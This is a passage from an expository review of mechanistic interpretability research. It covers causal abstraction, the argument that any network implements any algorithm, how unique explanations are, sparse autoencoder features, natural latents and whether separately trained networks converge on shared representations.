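Swapping h₁ and h₂ together in the same-or-different network avoids the problem, because the result, (1, 0, 0, 1), is what the input (1, 0, 0, 1) produces. For trained networks, Grant and colleagues add a term to the search that pulls each altered vector towards the average of natural vectors with the same values of the causal variables. On artificial data, this reduced a measure of the distance between altered and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while interchange intervention accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting alignments also worked better on types of input left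 out of the search. Some risk remains, and they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

### Where an abstraction holds

An accuracy of 78% could mean that a causal model is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is exactly right on some inputs and useless on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a way to distinguish these cases. They test pairs of inputs that the network answers correctly, swapping the relevant activations in both directions. If the causal model predicts both results, they link the two inputs. They then look for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

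We can try the method by hand on the faulty alignment that matched B1 to h₁ alone. That alignment's accuracy is 69% overall, but every swap works among the 12 inputs whose first pair isn't (0, 1). Every failure therefore involves at least one of the four inputs whose first pair is (0, 1), which indicates that the missing unit is h₂.

Li and colleagues' first test used a version of GPT-2 trained to compute "(p and q) or r", where p, q and r are statements that are each true half the time. A location in layer 7 scored 78% when tested as the carrier of the final answer, but it probably carries r instead. In the main group of linked inputs, "p and q" was always false, so the answer depended only on r, and a location that carried only r would score about 81%. When they repeated the procedure on "p and q", they separated p from q and concluded that the network computes the formula as written, not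 the equivalent "(p or r) and (q or r)".

They also tested how Gemma 2, a small open network from Google, retrieves information from a list of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer". They hypothesized that it finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of pairs were linked, but the hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last, and failed for the six in between. A classifier using features from inside the network picked out new inputs on which the hypothesis held with 98% accuracy under swaps.

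However, high accuracy within a group doesn't always support the causal model. In a third test, on Llama 3.1, Li and colleagues looked for a subspace that stores the language spoken in a city. Accuracy was 14.3% overall but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer unchanged, so a subspace with no effect would pass that test. They conclude that the subspace doesn't represent language in general. For a group to count in favour of a causal model, its members must differ in the variable under test, as the four list positions do in Gemma 2.

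## The argument that any network implements any algorithm

An interchange intervention can test a causal model only with an alignment map, which specifies what in the activations counts as each variable in the model. If researchers may choose any map, a causal model that has little to do with the network may still pass every test. Philosophers encountered the same problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

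### Rocks, clocks and dials

In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary rock runs every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a list of states and a rule for which state follows which. For example, one automaton alternates between two states, A and B.

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) sets out the construction for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, because radiation from its surroundings keeps altering it. Let "A" stand for all the physical states the rock passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and "B" for those in the second, fourth and sixth. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton does. The same method works for any other automaton that takes no input. Shagrir recounts a similar claim by the philosopher John Searle,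 who said the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

If having a mind just means running the right program, then a rock has a mind. Putnam concluded that a theory of mind can't be based on computation.

The mathematician Max Newman raised this worry in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's view that physics reveals only the structure of the world, meaning how things are related and not what they are. Newman pointed out that any collection of things has every structure that its size allows, because one can always define relations that produce it. For example, seven pebbles form a family tree if one calls the first the "parent" of the second and third, and so on. The claim that the world has a certain structure therefore means only that it contains enough things, unless one also limits which relations count.

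Chalmers objected that a real implementation must go from A to B however it got into A. If someone had kicked the rock at 12:03, it might have entered a physical state that belongs to neither of Putnam's groups. An automaton may also have states that it never enters on a given run, such as a state C that would lead to D. Putnam's mapping doesn't assign any states of the rock to C, let alone ensure that they would lead to D. Chalmers did not rely on the objection that Putnam's groupings are unnatural, because it is hard to say precisely which groupings are natural.

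Chalmers then showed that even these demands are easy to meet. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it (marks on a rock can serve as the dial). With the dial at 1, successive clock states can stand for the automaton's states A, B, A, B. With the dial at 2, they can stand for C, D and the states that follow. Any object with both parts therefore runs every automaton that takes no input, and would have behaved correctly from any starting state.

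His stronger requirement, as Geiger and colleagues describe it, was that each state of the automaton be a list of components, each with its own part of the physical system. In the circuit that compares two pairs of objects, one part would have to register whether the first pair matches and another whether the second does. Changing either part would have to produce the right effect whatever state the other was in, which is much more than a rock's minute-by-minute states provide.

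Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replied with a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited period every ordinary object goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton does on one run. Chalmers had already granted something like this, but denied that matching one run amounts to implementing the automaton. Researchers who study neural networks can avoid this dispute because they can put a network into states it would not otherwise enter and observe what follows.

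### Five premises and a map

Causal abstraction seems to meet both of Chalmers's demands. It tests what would happen if a variable had a different value, and it gives each variable its own part of the re-described activations. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this isn't enough. Given five premises, some alignment map makes any algorithm for a task a perfect abstraction of any network that solves the task. The premises are:

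1. The inputs are countable, so someone could list them one after another, even if the list never ended. Sentences and digital images both qualify.
2. No layer loses information about the input. Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some vector at that layer makes the rest of the network give it.
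4. The order of computation can match. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task, giving the right answer on every input.

These premises are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the second with probability 1, provided the arithmetic is exact. They also ran ten tests on a small trained network, each with 1,280,000 random inputs, and never found two inputs that produced the same activations. The third premise can fail for text networks, because some can't produce certain words whatever their activations are, but this seems to be rare.

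The earlier network gives a small example of how the map works. Its two hidden units hold its inputs rotated by 20°, and it answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only if both inputs are 1. A different algorithm gives the same answers. It first computes S, which is 1 if the two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise, and then answers "true" if S and the first input are both 1. Nobody designed this network with S in mind, and neither hidden unit computes it.

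The map gives each hidden vector two new coordinates, chosen so that either one identifies the input by itself:

| Input | Hidden units | h₁ + h₂ | New coordinates | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0.60 | (2, 2) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0.94, 0.34) | 1.28 | (3, 3) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | (4, 4) | 1 |

The first coordinate plays the role of S, with 1 and 4 meaning "equal" and 2 and 3 meaning "unequal". The second coordinate is spare and records the base input.

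Suppose a researcher swaps S from the source (0, 0) into the base (1, 0). The result combines the first coordinate of (1, 1) with the second coordinate of (3, 3), which gives (1, 3). No input produces this pair, so the map can send it back to any unused hidden vector. The algorithm's answer should now be "true", because S and the base's first input are both 1. The map therefore sends (1, 3) to a vector such as (5, 0), for which the network outputs "true". Swapping S from (1, 1) into (0, 1) gives (4, 2). The answer should then be "false", so the map sends this pair to (−5, 0).

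Three of the twelve mixed pairs should give "true" and the other nine "false". If a map sends each pair to an unused vector that produces the correct answer, its interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

The general proof does the same thing layer by layer. Countably many inputs can produce only countably many swaps, but uncountably many vectors produce each answer, because a small enough change to a vector doesn't change the answer. There is therefore always an unused vector available for the map. The theorem also allows several variables to share a layer and more than one of them to be swapped at once.

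### Aligning networks that cannot do the task

An existence proof doesn't show that anyone could find such a map in practice, so Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds. One uses individual units, another uses rotations, and the third is a reversible neural network, which can transform activation space nonlinearly and run backwards to recover the original vector.

The first task was to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. When the maps were rotations, accuracy for the algorithm that compares each pair separately fell sharply by the third layer, as in the original work on alignment search. When the maps were reversible networks, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so the apparent disappearance of the variables depended on the choice of map. The most complex maps reached over 80% even when the network under study was untrained and had random weights.

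A more realistic test used networks from the open Pythia family and sentences about two people, like those in the experiments on GPT-2. One sentence introduced Juana and Kristi and broke off after "Kristi gave it to", so the correct next word was "Juana". The proposed algorithm chooses the answer using a variable that encodes whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Networks with 160 million and 410 million weights learn this task, but those with 31 million and 70 million never do. Yet reversible maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained versions of all four networks, and somewhat less well with the fully trained versions of the two smaller ones.

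These networks do not satisfy the fifth premise, which ensures that the network is right when nobody intervenes. A flexible map can still make an untrained network give correct answers under intervention, even if the network gives wrong answers without intervention. Swapping between two different inputs can produce a new vector, which the map can send wherever it needs to go to produce the correct answer.

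The search did not always succeed. For the task with two pairs, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer directly. Accuracy stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. A reversible map trained on 1,280,000 swaps scored below 55% even on those same swaps. When trained on only 1,000, it scored above 99% on them, evidently because it could memorise that many but not over a million.

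The hidden vectors help explain why. In the third layer, the closest vectors for inputs with the same answer were only about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.09 for inputs with different answers. The vectors still differed slightly depending on which objects the network received, but a map would have to magnify these tiny differences to recover the objects. Geiger and colleagues cite the difficulty of finding such maps as a general result, but it applies much more to this algorithm than to the others.

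Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss anything a network encodes nonlinearly, but if they allow every map, they can find any algorithm they look for. More complex maps generally raise accuracy, and there is no agreed rule for how much complexity to accept.

### Restricting the map

The usual solution is to allow only linear maps, and no linear map works in the example with S. For the base input (1, 0), h₁ + h₂ is 1.28. Swapping in S from either (0, 0) or (1, 1) should make the answer "true", so each swap must raise the sum by more than 0.52. The difference between (0, 1) and the base equals the sum of the differences for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so with a linear map, the effect of swapping from (0, 1) is the sum of the other two effects. That swap would raise h₁ + h₂ by more than 1.04 and also give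 "true", but the algorithm requires "false". The restriction therefore rules out S but still allows the rotation that recovers the network's two inputs.

Sutter and colleagues also tested the restriction on networks whose algorithm they knew. The input was three pairs of objects, and the correct answer was "true" if the objects matched within both the first and second pairs, or within both the second and third. One algorithm computes whether each of these two conditions holds, then checks whether at least one does. The other, which always gives the same answer, computes whether the second pair matches and whether at least one of the other pairs does, then checks that both are true.

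One network was trained to store the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, and another was trained to store the second algorithm's variables in its own second layer.

| Algorithm built into the network | Accuracy for that algorithm, linear map | Accuracy for the other algorithm, linear map | Both algorithms, reversible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two joint conditions | About 100% | About 75% | Close to 100% |
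| Second pair and either other pair | About 100% | About 65% | About 100% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, and reversible maps did not. But the training had placed the variables in specified units, so a linear map was guaranteed to be able to find them. The experiment shows that linear maps can distinguish algorithms when the variables are linearly encoded, but not that ordinary training encodes them that way.

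That is the main assumption behind the restriction. It has some support, because later parts of a network can easily use linearly decodable information. Geiger and colleagues also report that nobody has yet found a non-linearly encoded causal variable in a large pretrained text network, although there are examples in smaller networks. But most researchers have looked with linear methods, so the absence of examples is weaker evidence than it seems. On the Pythia task, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even linear maps may add computation that the network doesn't do.

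*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a stricter version, which requires linear maps in both directions between the network and its simplified description. Neither map may lengthen any vector, so a map can't turn a faint trace of a variable into a strong signal merely by amplifying it. Even so, according to the paper, more than one alignment may connect the same network and causal model.

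Researchers could also take restrictions from a theory of the task. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes using linguistics in this way, with case studies on the sounds of speech and the structure of words. For example, the vocal cords vibrate for *b* but not *p*, and the same difference separates *d* from *t*. Researchers could require a map for a speech network to use a single variable for this difference, so that the swap that turns *b* into *p* also turns *d* into *t*. This requirement would rule out a map that treated each sound as a separate case.

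This kind of restriction doesn't presuppose any particular geometry, and it can turn out to be wrong. But it assumes that the network divides up speech as linguists do. If every permitted map fails, the network may lack the variable, or it may do the task differently. Tasks without a well-developed theory, such as pursuing a goal over a long conversation, provide less basis for such restrictions.

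### Charging for complexity

Researchers could penalize maps for complexity instead of banning complicated ones. The map for S needed a separate entry for each of its twelve mixed pairs, and with a thousand inputs it would need 999,000 entries. The rotation that recovers the network's inputs needs only one number, the angle of 20°, however many swaps the researcher tries.

Sutter and colleagues' results suggest that how complex a map must be to reach high accuracy depends on the network's training. The largest Pythia network they tested began to learn the name task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible map gave near-perfect accuracy before and after that point. One- and two-layer maps reached perfect accuracy only later in training, and linear maps approached it only in the fully trained network. Accuracy with linear maps followed the network's own performance much more closely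 than accuracy with the eight-layer map did.

A map's length can be misleading, though. Someone could replace the twelve entries for S with a short instruction to run the algorithm and then pick an unused vector that gives its answer. This map would be short because the algorithm is short, but the network would do little more than turn vectors into answers. The map for an untrained Pythia network may have the same defect, since it gets correct answers from a network that hasn't learned them.

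The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* makes this point with something even simpler than a rock, a list of whole numbers. The list "implements" any program if 1 stands for the program's first step, 2 for its second, and so on. But this mapping just lists the program's steps, so whoever writes it has to do the whole computation. The post denies that every mapping has this problem. By this standard, a good mapping should leave most of the computing to the network.

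Penalizing complexity excludes lookup tables without assuming that everything is linear. It requires a way to measure complexity and a way to weigh it against accuracy. Researchers studying probes faced the same choice and reached no consensus. Description length measures both complexity and inaccuracy in bits, but the result depends on the language used to describe the map.

Comparing the network with a randomised copy can help if the map family is weak enough, but not when a reversible map scores 100% on both, as happened with Pythia. Researchers then have to change the map or the test.

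### Success on unseen inputs

The training and test data in the main Pythia experiment shared names but no sentences. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the network with 410 million weights, using one set of names to find the map and another to test it. They no longer found a working alignment for the untrained network. For the trained network, the reversible map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. The untrained network's earlier success had probably depended on what the map had learned about particular names.

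This test separated the two networks without ruling out non-linear encoding. The theorem still holds, since it guarantees that a perfect map exists for the new names too, but not that anyone can find that map without seeing those names.

The difficulty is choosing the right kind of new inputs. A network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, might copy x₁ into a hidden unit, copy that unit to its output, and ignore x₂. Suppose the two inputs are equal in all the available data. A causal model with three variables in a chain, Y₁ → Y₂ → Y₃, describes this network correctly if Y₁ stands for x₁, Y₂ for the hidden unit and Y₃ for the output.

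The tests succeed equally well if Y₁ stands for x₂. On the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), x₂ matches the hidden unit, and setting that unit to either value changes the output as the causal model predicts. But this alignment wrongly treats x₂ as the cause of the output. On the input (1, 0), it predicts an output of 0, but the network gives 1. The alignment is also linear and extremely simple, so neither of the earlier restrictions excludes it.

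Restricting the explanation to cases where the inputs are equal makes its predictions correct, but the network still doesn't use x₂. New data would expose the mistake only if they included cases where the two inputs differ. More generally, no test on a limited set of inputs is conclusive, because someone could build a network that follows a causal model on all of those inputs and departs from it on others.

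Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers should state which hypotheses they can't distinguish with their evidence, a set they call an *equivalence class*. Two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, may look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, an input in which x₁ and x₂ are unequal distinguishes the two alignments.

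They also rank claims on a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs, from lowest to highest, are correlations, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. An alignment with an untrained Pythia network belongs on the middle rung. It shows that a certain swap, made through a certain map, changes the answer on sentences like those in the test, but not that the network keeps track of the order of the names.

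*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* requires, among other things, that the findings behind a general claim hold when the kind of input changes and that interventions can be combined. The second requirement does not rule out Sutter and colleagues' maps, which are built to handle several swaps at once. Changing the kind of input is a stronger test, as the results with new names showed.

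### Implementing without explaining

Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem by accepting that these networks implement all these algorithms. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if some re-description of its activations makes the algorithm an abstraction of it. The unrestricted maps qualify because they match every change to a variable in the algorithm with an operation on the network that has the predicted effect, and an experimenter can change one variable without disturbing the others. But Geiger and colleagues deny that every such implementation explains how the network succeeds.

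Their example is another circuit for comparing two pairs. It computes D₁, which is 1 if the first pair matches. It also computes the final answer, D₂, directly from all four inputs. It outputs D₂ and never uses D₁. One can still recover the missing variable for the second pair, B₂, by setting it to 1 whenever D₁ and D₂ are equal. For instance, if the first pair matches and the answer is "same", the second pair must match too.

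With this re-description, the circuit implements the algorithm that checks each pair separately and then compares the results. But the matching interventions are strange. To set B₁, the variable for the first pair, to 0, an experimenter has to set D₁ to 0 and rewire D₂ so that it computes whether the *second* pair differs. It is hard to believe that the circuit works by comparing two results when one of them exists only in the re-description.

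Geiger and colleagues trace this reaction to what people want from explanations. Someone who cared only about this circuit's answers to these inputs would have little reason to want more than the map. Usually, though, researchers have seen only a small part of what a system can do, and want to predict its behaviour on new inputs or after further training. The task may also be open-ended. If a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces by judging each pair separately, we expect the child to manage pairs of arrows too, as long as the child can tell up from down. If the state that stood for matching faces doesn't also stand for matching arrows, it never represented sameness in general.

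An algorithm can support such predictions only if the network's ordinary processing puts new inputs into the same states. A map that assigns a vector to every known swap gives no reason to expect this. Simple, general algorithms are more likely to meet this condition, partly because learning systems tend to find compact solutions to difficult tasks. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on maps to depend on the kind of system and task, with linearity as one reasonable choice among several.

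This position counts any network as an implementation of any algorithm, so the claim that a network implements some algorithm is barely informative by itself. The position's weak point is its notion of control. In an untrained Pythia network, the experimenter can produce either name on demand, but the map has learned which name to produce, so this control is more evidence about the map than about the network.

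The position also assumes that explanation is tied to prediction, and that researchers know which predictions they care about. Someone who wants to know what really happens inside a network may find this unsatisfying, because the answer could change with the question. Geiger and colleagues accept that consequence, and they also accept one for the theory of representation. If a loose map can give almost any causal role to some part of a network, then filling the role isn't enough to explain what the network will do next. A researcher who claims to have found a goal this way would also have to show that the same state predicts the network's choices in situations that weren't used to find it.

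## Whether the best pattern is unique

Even when researchers allow only simple alignment maps, several explanations may fit the same network. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data and stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call an explanation of a neural network identifiable if it is the only one that passes the chosen tests. They checked for this in networks small enough that a computer could try a very large share of the possible explanations.

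### Counting the explanations of a small network

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of the inputs is 1. Researchers usually explain such a network in one of two ways. One is to look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that gives the right answers on its own, and then work out what each unit in it does. The other is to start from an algorithm and search the activations for its variables, as in distributed alignment search.

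Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then labeled each unit as a logic gate, such as AND (both inputs are 1) or OR (at least one is), and found an average of 536 consistent sets of labels per circuit.

A smaller network shows how one unit can have two labels. Suppose it computes

h₁ = x₁ + x₂  h₂ = max(0, 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1)  y = 3h₁ − 2h₂

and answers "true" if y is above 0.5.

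| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | true |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 0 | false |

If h₁ counts as on above 0 and h₂ counts as on only at 3, then h₁ is OR, h₂ is AND, and the answer is true when OR is on and AND is off. If h₁ instead counts as on only at 2 and h₂ counts as on above 0, then h₁ is AND, h₂ is OR, and the same rule still gives the right answer for all four inputs.

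An interchange intervention can decide between these labellings. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (0, 0), and we replace the base value of h₁ with its source value. If h₁ is AND, it is off on both inputs, so the answer should remain "true". But y becomes −2, so the answer changes to "false", as expected if h₁ is OR. The first labelling predicts the result of every such swap. Many of the labellings that Méloux and colleagues counted might fail a test like this.

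However, their other search did use interchange interventions. They tested groups of units as possible locations for each gate in two XOR algorithms and found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

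I think these counts exaggerate the problem somewhat. If one layer passes a value unchanged to the next, the value has two locations. Méloux and colleagues count these as incompatible explanations, although both can be correct. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so its behaviour can rule out few explanations. The number of explanations fell when they trained networks to compute several gates at once, up to about four. Networks trained on text do far more than that, but they also have far more units, which could increase the number of explanations, and nobody knows which effect is stronger.

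### Features that depend on the search

Exhaustive search is impossible in a large network, so researchers often look for features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a simple separate network trained on the activations of one layer. It turns each activation vector into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, as in the linear representation hypothesis. Each number is the strength of one feature on the current input. Researchers train the autoencoder to rebuild the vectors accurately with few active features. For a layer of 2,304 units, the list might have 73,728 entries, of which about 160 are active at a time. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

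If a network had one true set of features and a sparse autoencoder found it, a second autoencoder trained from a different random start should find the same set. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing the features of two autoencoders so that the pairs were as similar as possible. Each feature has one direction for detecting it and another for rebuilding the activation vector. They counted a feature as shared if both directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding directions of the same partner.

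Two autoencoders for a Pythia network with 160 million weights shared 42% of their roughly 32,000 features. Two for a Llama 3 network with 8 billion weights shared 30% of about 131,000. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of one run's features appeared in no other run. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature matched to it in another run responded to single characters inside longer words. A single run would therefore miss some of what a network represents. Longer training increased the overlap, as did an older way of enforcing sparsity, but larger autoencoders overlapped less.

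The number of features in an autoencoder also affects which features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2. By *canonical* they mean unique, complete and indivisible. To test completeness, they added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If this made the rebuilt vectors more accurate, the smaller one had been missing something. For example, an autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no counterpart in the smallest autoencoder.

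Features in large autoencoders may also be combinations of simpler features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time, such as "blue" and "square". Nine features, one for each combination, need only one active at a time. Training rewards having few active features, so it favours combined features such as "blue square" once the autoencoder has room for all nine.

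Leask and colleagues looked for such compounds by training a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. It approximated each direction by combining about four of 2,304 more basic ones. For instance, it broke the direction for Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that begin with E, among others. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation among the feature directions.

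Sparse autoencoders also find features in networks that have learned nothing. A common way to score features is to have a language model describe each one from examples, then check whether the description helps it recognise where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) scored features this way for Pythia networks with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and for versions with random weights. The scores were often similar, especially for the larger networks. But most features in the random networks responded to only one word or a few, whatever the layer, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues argue that these scores aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has found something learned, though they don't deny that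 it can.

In a follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, every feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On a Gemma 2 network, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of changing one fact without disturbing others, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. If features can score well without moving far from where they started, different starting points will produce different features, which may help explain the differences between runs.

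Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activation vectors, each by adding together about 20 of 3,200 known directions. Some directions were used much more often than others. All four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in these vectors, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9%, so a unique answer can sometimes be found. But an autoencoder can also compress data well using features other than those that produced the data.

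### Natural latents

The instability of one method doesn't show that there is nothing unique to find. Some concepts may be ones that any good predictor can recover, because of how the world is arranged. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when this is so. A *latent* is a variable that someone uses to explain observations without observing it directly. It is *natural* over two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

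- **Mediation:** for someone who knows the latent, X₁ carries no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to determine the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

In a gas that has settled to an even temperature, the temperature is approximately a natural latent for any two well-separated regions. Measuring either region gives almost exactly the same temperature, so redundancy nearly holds. Mediation nearly holds too, because once the temperature is known, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region give almost no information about those in the other.

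Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything that could happen in X₁ and X₂, but explain it with different latents, each of which meets the mediation condition. If Alice's latent is also redundant, the theorem implies that it is a function of Bob's, so anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out Alice's. This is because X₁ and X₂ both contain the value of Alice's latent, and Bob's latent accounts for all the information X₁ and X₂ share. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

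Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂.

The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the first had more heads or tails. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

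We can also use these conditions to choose among the eight closed groupings of the six-state system in which each state x leads to x + 2, modulo 6. Let X₁ be the current state and X₂ the state three, four or five steps later, each equally likely. If X₁ is even, X₂ is equally likely to be 0, 2 or 4, and if X₁ is odd, X₂ is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 5. We can tell from either observation whether the system is in its even or its odd cycle, and once we know the cycle, X₁ doesn't help us predict X₂ any better. Grouping the states into odd and even is the only one of the eight groupings that meets both conditions. Pairing 0 with 1, 2 with 3 and 4 with 5 fails because we can't tell from X₂ which pair the system started in. But if X₂ is always the next state, the only natural latent is the exact state. Which latent is natural therefore depends on which parts of the world the observers compare.

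Natural latents don't always exist. Both halves of a film review usually show whether it is favourable, but they also share a film and a writer, so knowing only whether the review is favourable doesn't make the halves independent. A natural latent would have to include everything the two halves share, and each half would have to reveal all of it.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a network's activations represent Alice's latent in a simple form. It allows her latent to be any function of Bob's, however complicated, and with a complicated enough function, someone could read almost anything into a network. If Bob's latent is X₁, the theorem establishes only that someone could calculate the temperature from the raw data. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity to represent natural latents, because a natural latent contains the least information that can mediate, but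 they haven't proved this.

### Whether separately trained networks agree

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical picture of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. In one test, they gave photographs to one network and the photographs' captions to another. For each photograph, they counted how many of the ten nearest photographs in the first network's activation space had captions among the ten nearest to its own caption in the second's. This overlap was larger for more capable networks.

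In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the comparison on 1,024 images with captions and 204 pairs of networks. They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among all the items at once. They found two reasons why larger networks can look more alike by chance. CKA is higher for wide layers even if the data are unrelated, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best score. They corrected for both by shuffling the captions many times and counting only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

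After the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language network's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction may itself remove the trend. For one family of language networks, the correction changed a correlation of 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from properties of the individual networks. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best pair, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They consider it an open question whether networks converge on overall geometry.

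They also re-examined another team's finding that the overlap in neighbours falls sharply on larger collections. A photograph of a beagle might have other dogs as its ten nearest neighbours in a small collection, but other beagles in the same pose in a huge one. Overlap in the larger collection therefore requires agreement on finer details, which at least partly explains the drop.

Even real similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language networks with random weights had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The shared design of transformers must account for much of the similarity. Random networks may resemble one another only because they all preserve the structure of their input, so the lower score for trained networks doesn't mean that training makes them less alike in what they represent.

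*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also finds limited agreement. Three of the four networks it examined reliably grouped associated concepts, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that were worded differently. This is more consistent with the networks converging on which words tend to occur together than on what words mean.

Networks may also get the same answers by different methods. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes a way to check this without first working out what either method is. Researchers make variants of each network by changing only parts that don't matter for the task. If two networks use the same method, a variant of one should be more similar to the other network than to its own original about half the time. The score is 1 if this happens exactly half the time and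 0 if variants are always more similar to their own original.

On the task of completing sentences about two people, pairs of networks from the same family scored 0.73 or 0.92 on average, depending on the family. Pairs of one GPT-2 and one Pythia network averaged only 0.13. Earlier researchers had also found different circuits for this task in the two families.

### Harmless differences and real rivals

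Having several descriptions is harmless if they translate exactly into one another and make the same predictions, as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales do. Méloux and colleagues mention a less trivial case from physics, where Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of mechanics describe motion in different terms but predict the same experimental results. Jones and Brown's interpretations of Ella, by contrast, conflicted with each other.

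Identifiability results can show which differences are harmless. Many prove that a method recovers each *block* of coordinates, such as a plane in activation space, without fixing the axes inside it. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, studied causal models that match each variable to one whole block. They proved that such a model remains a causal abstraction of the network after any reversible change of coordinates within each block, or any reordering of the coordinates, provided the alignment changes to match. Any other reversible change of coordinates breaks at least one such abstraction, though it may preserve others.

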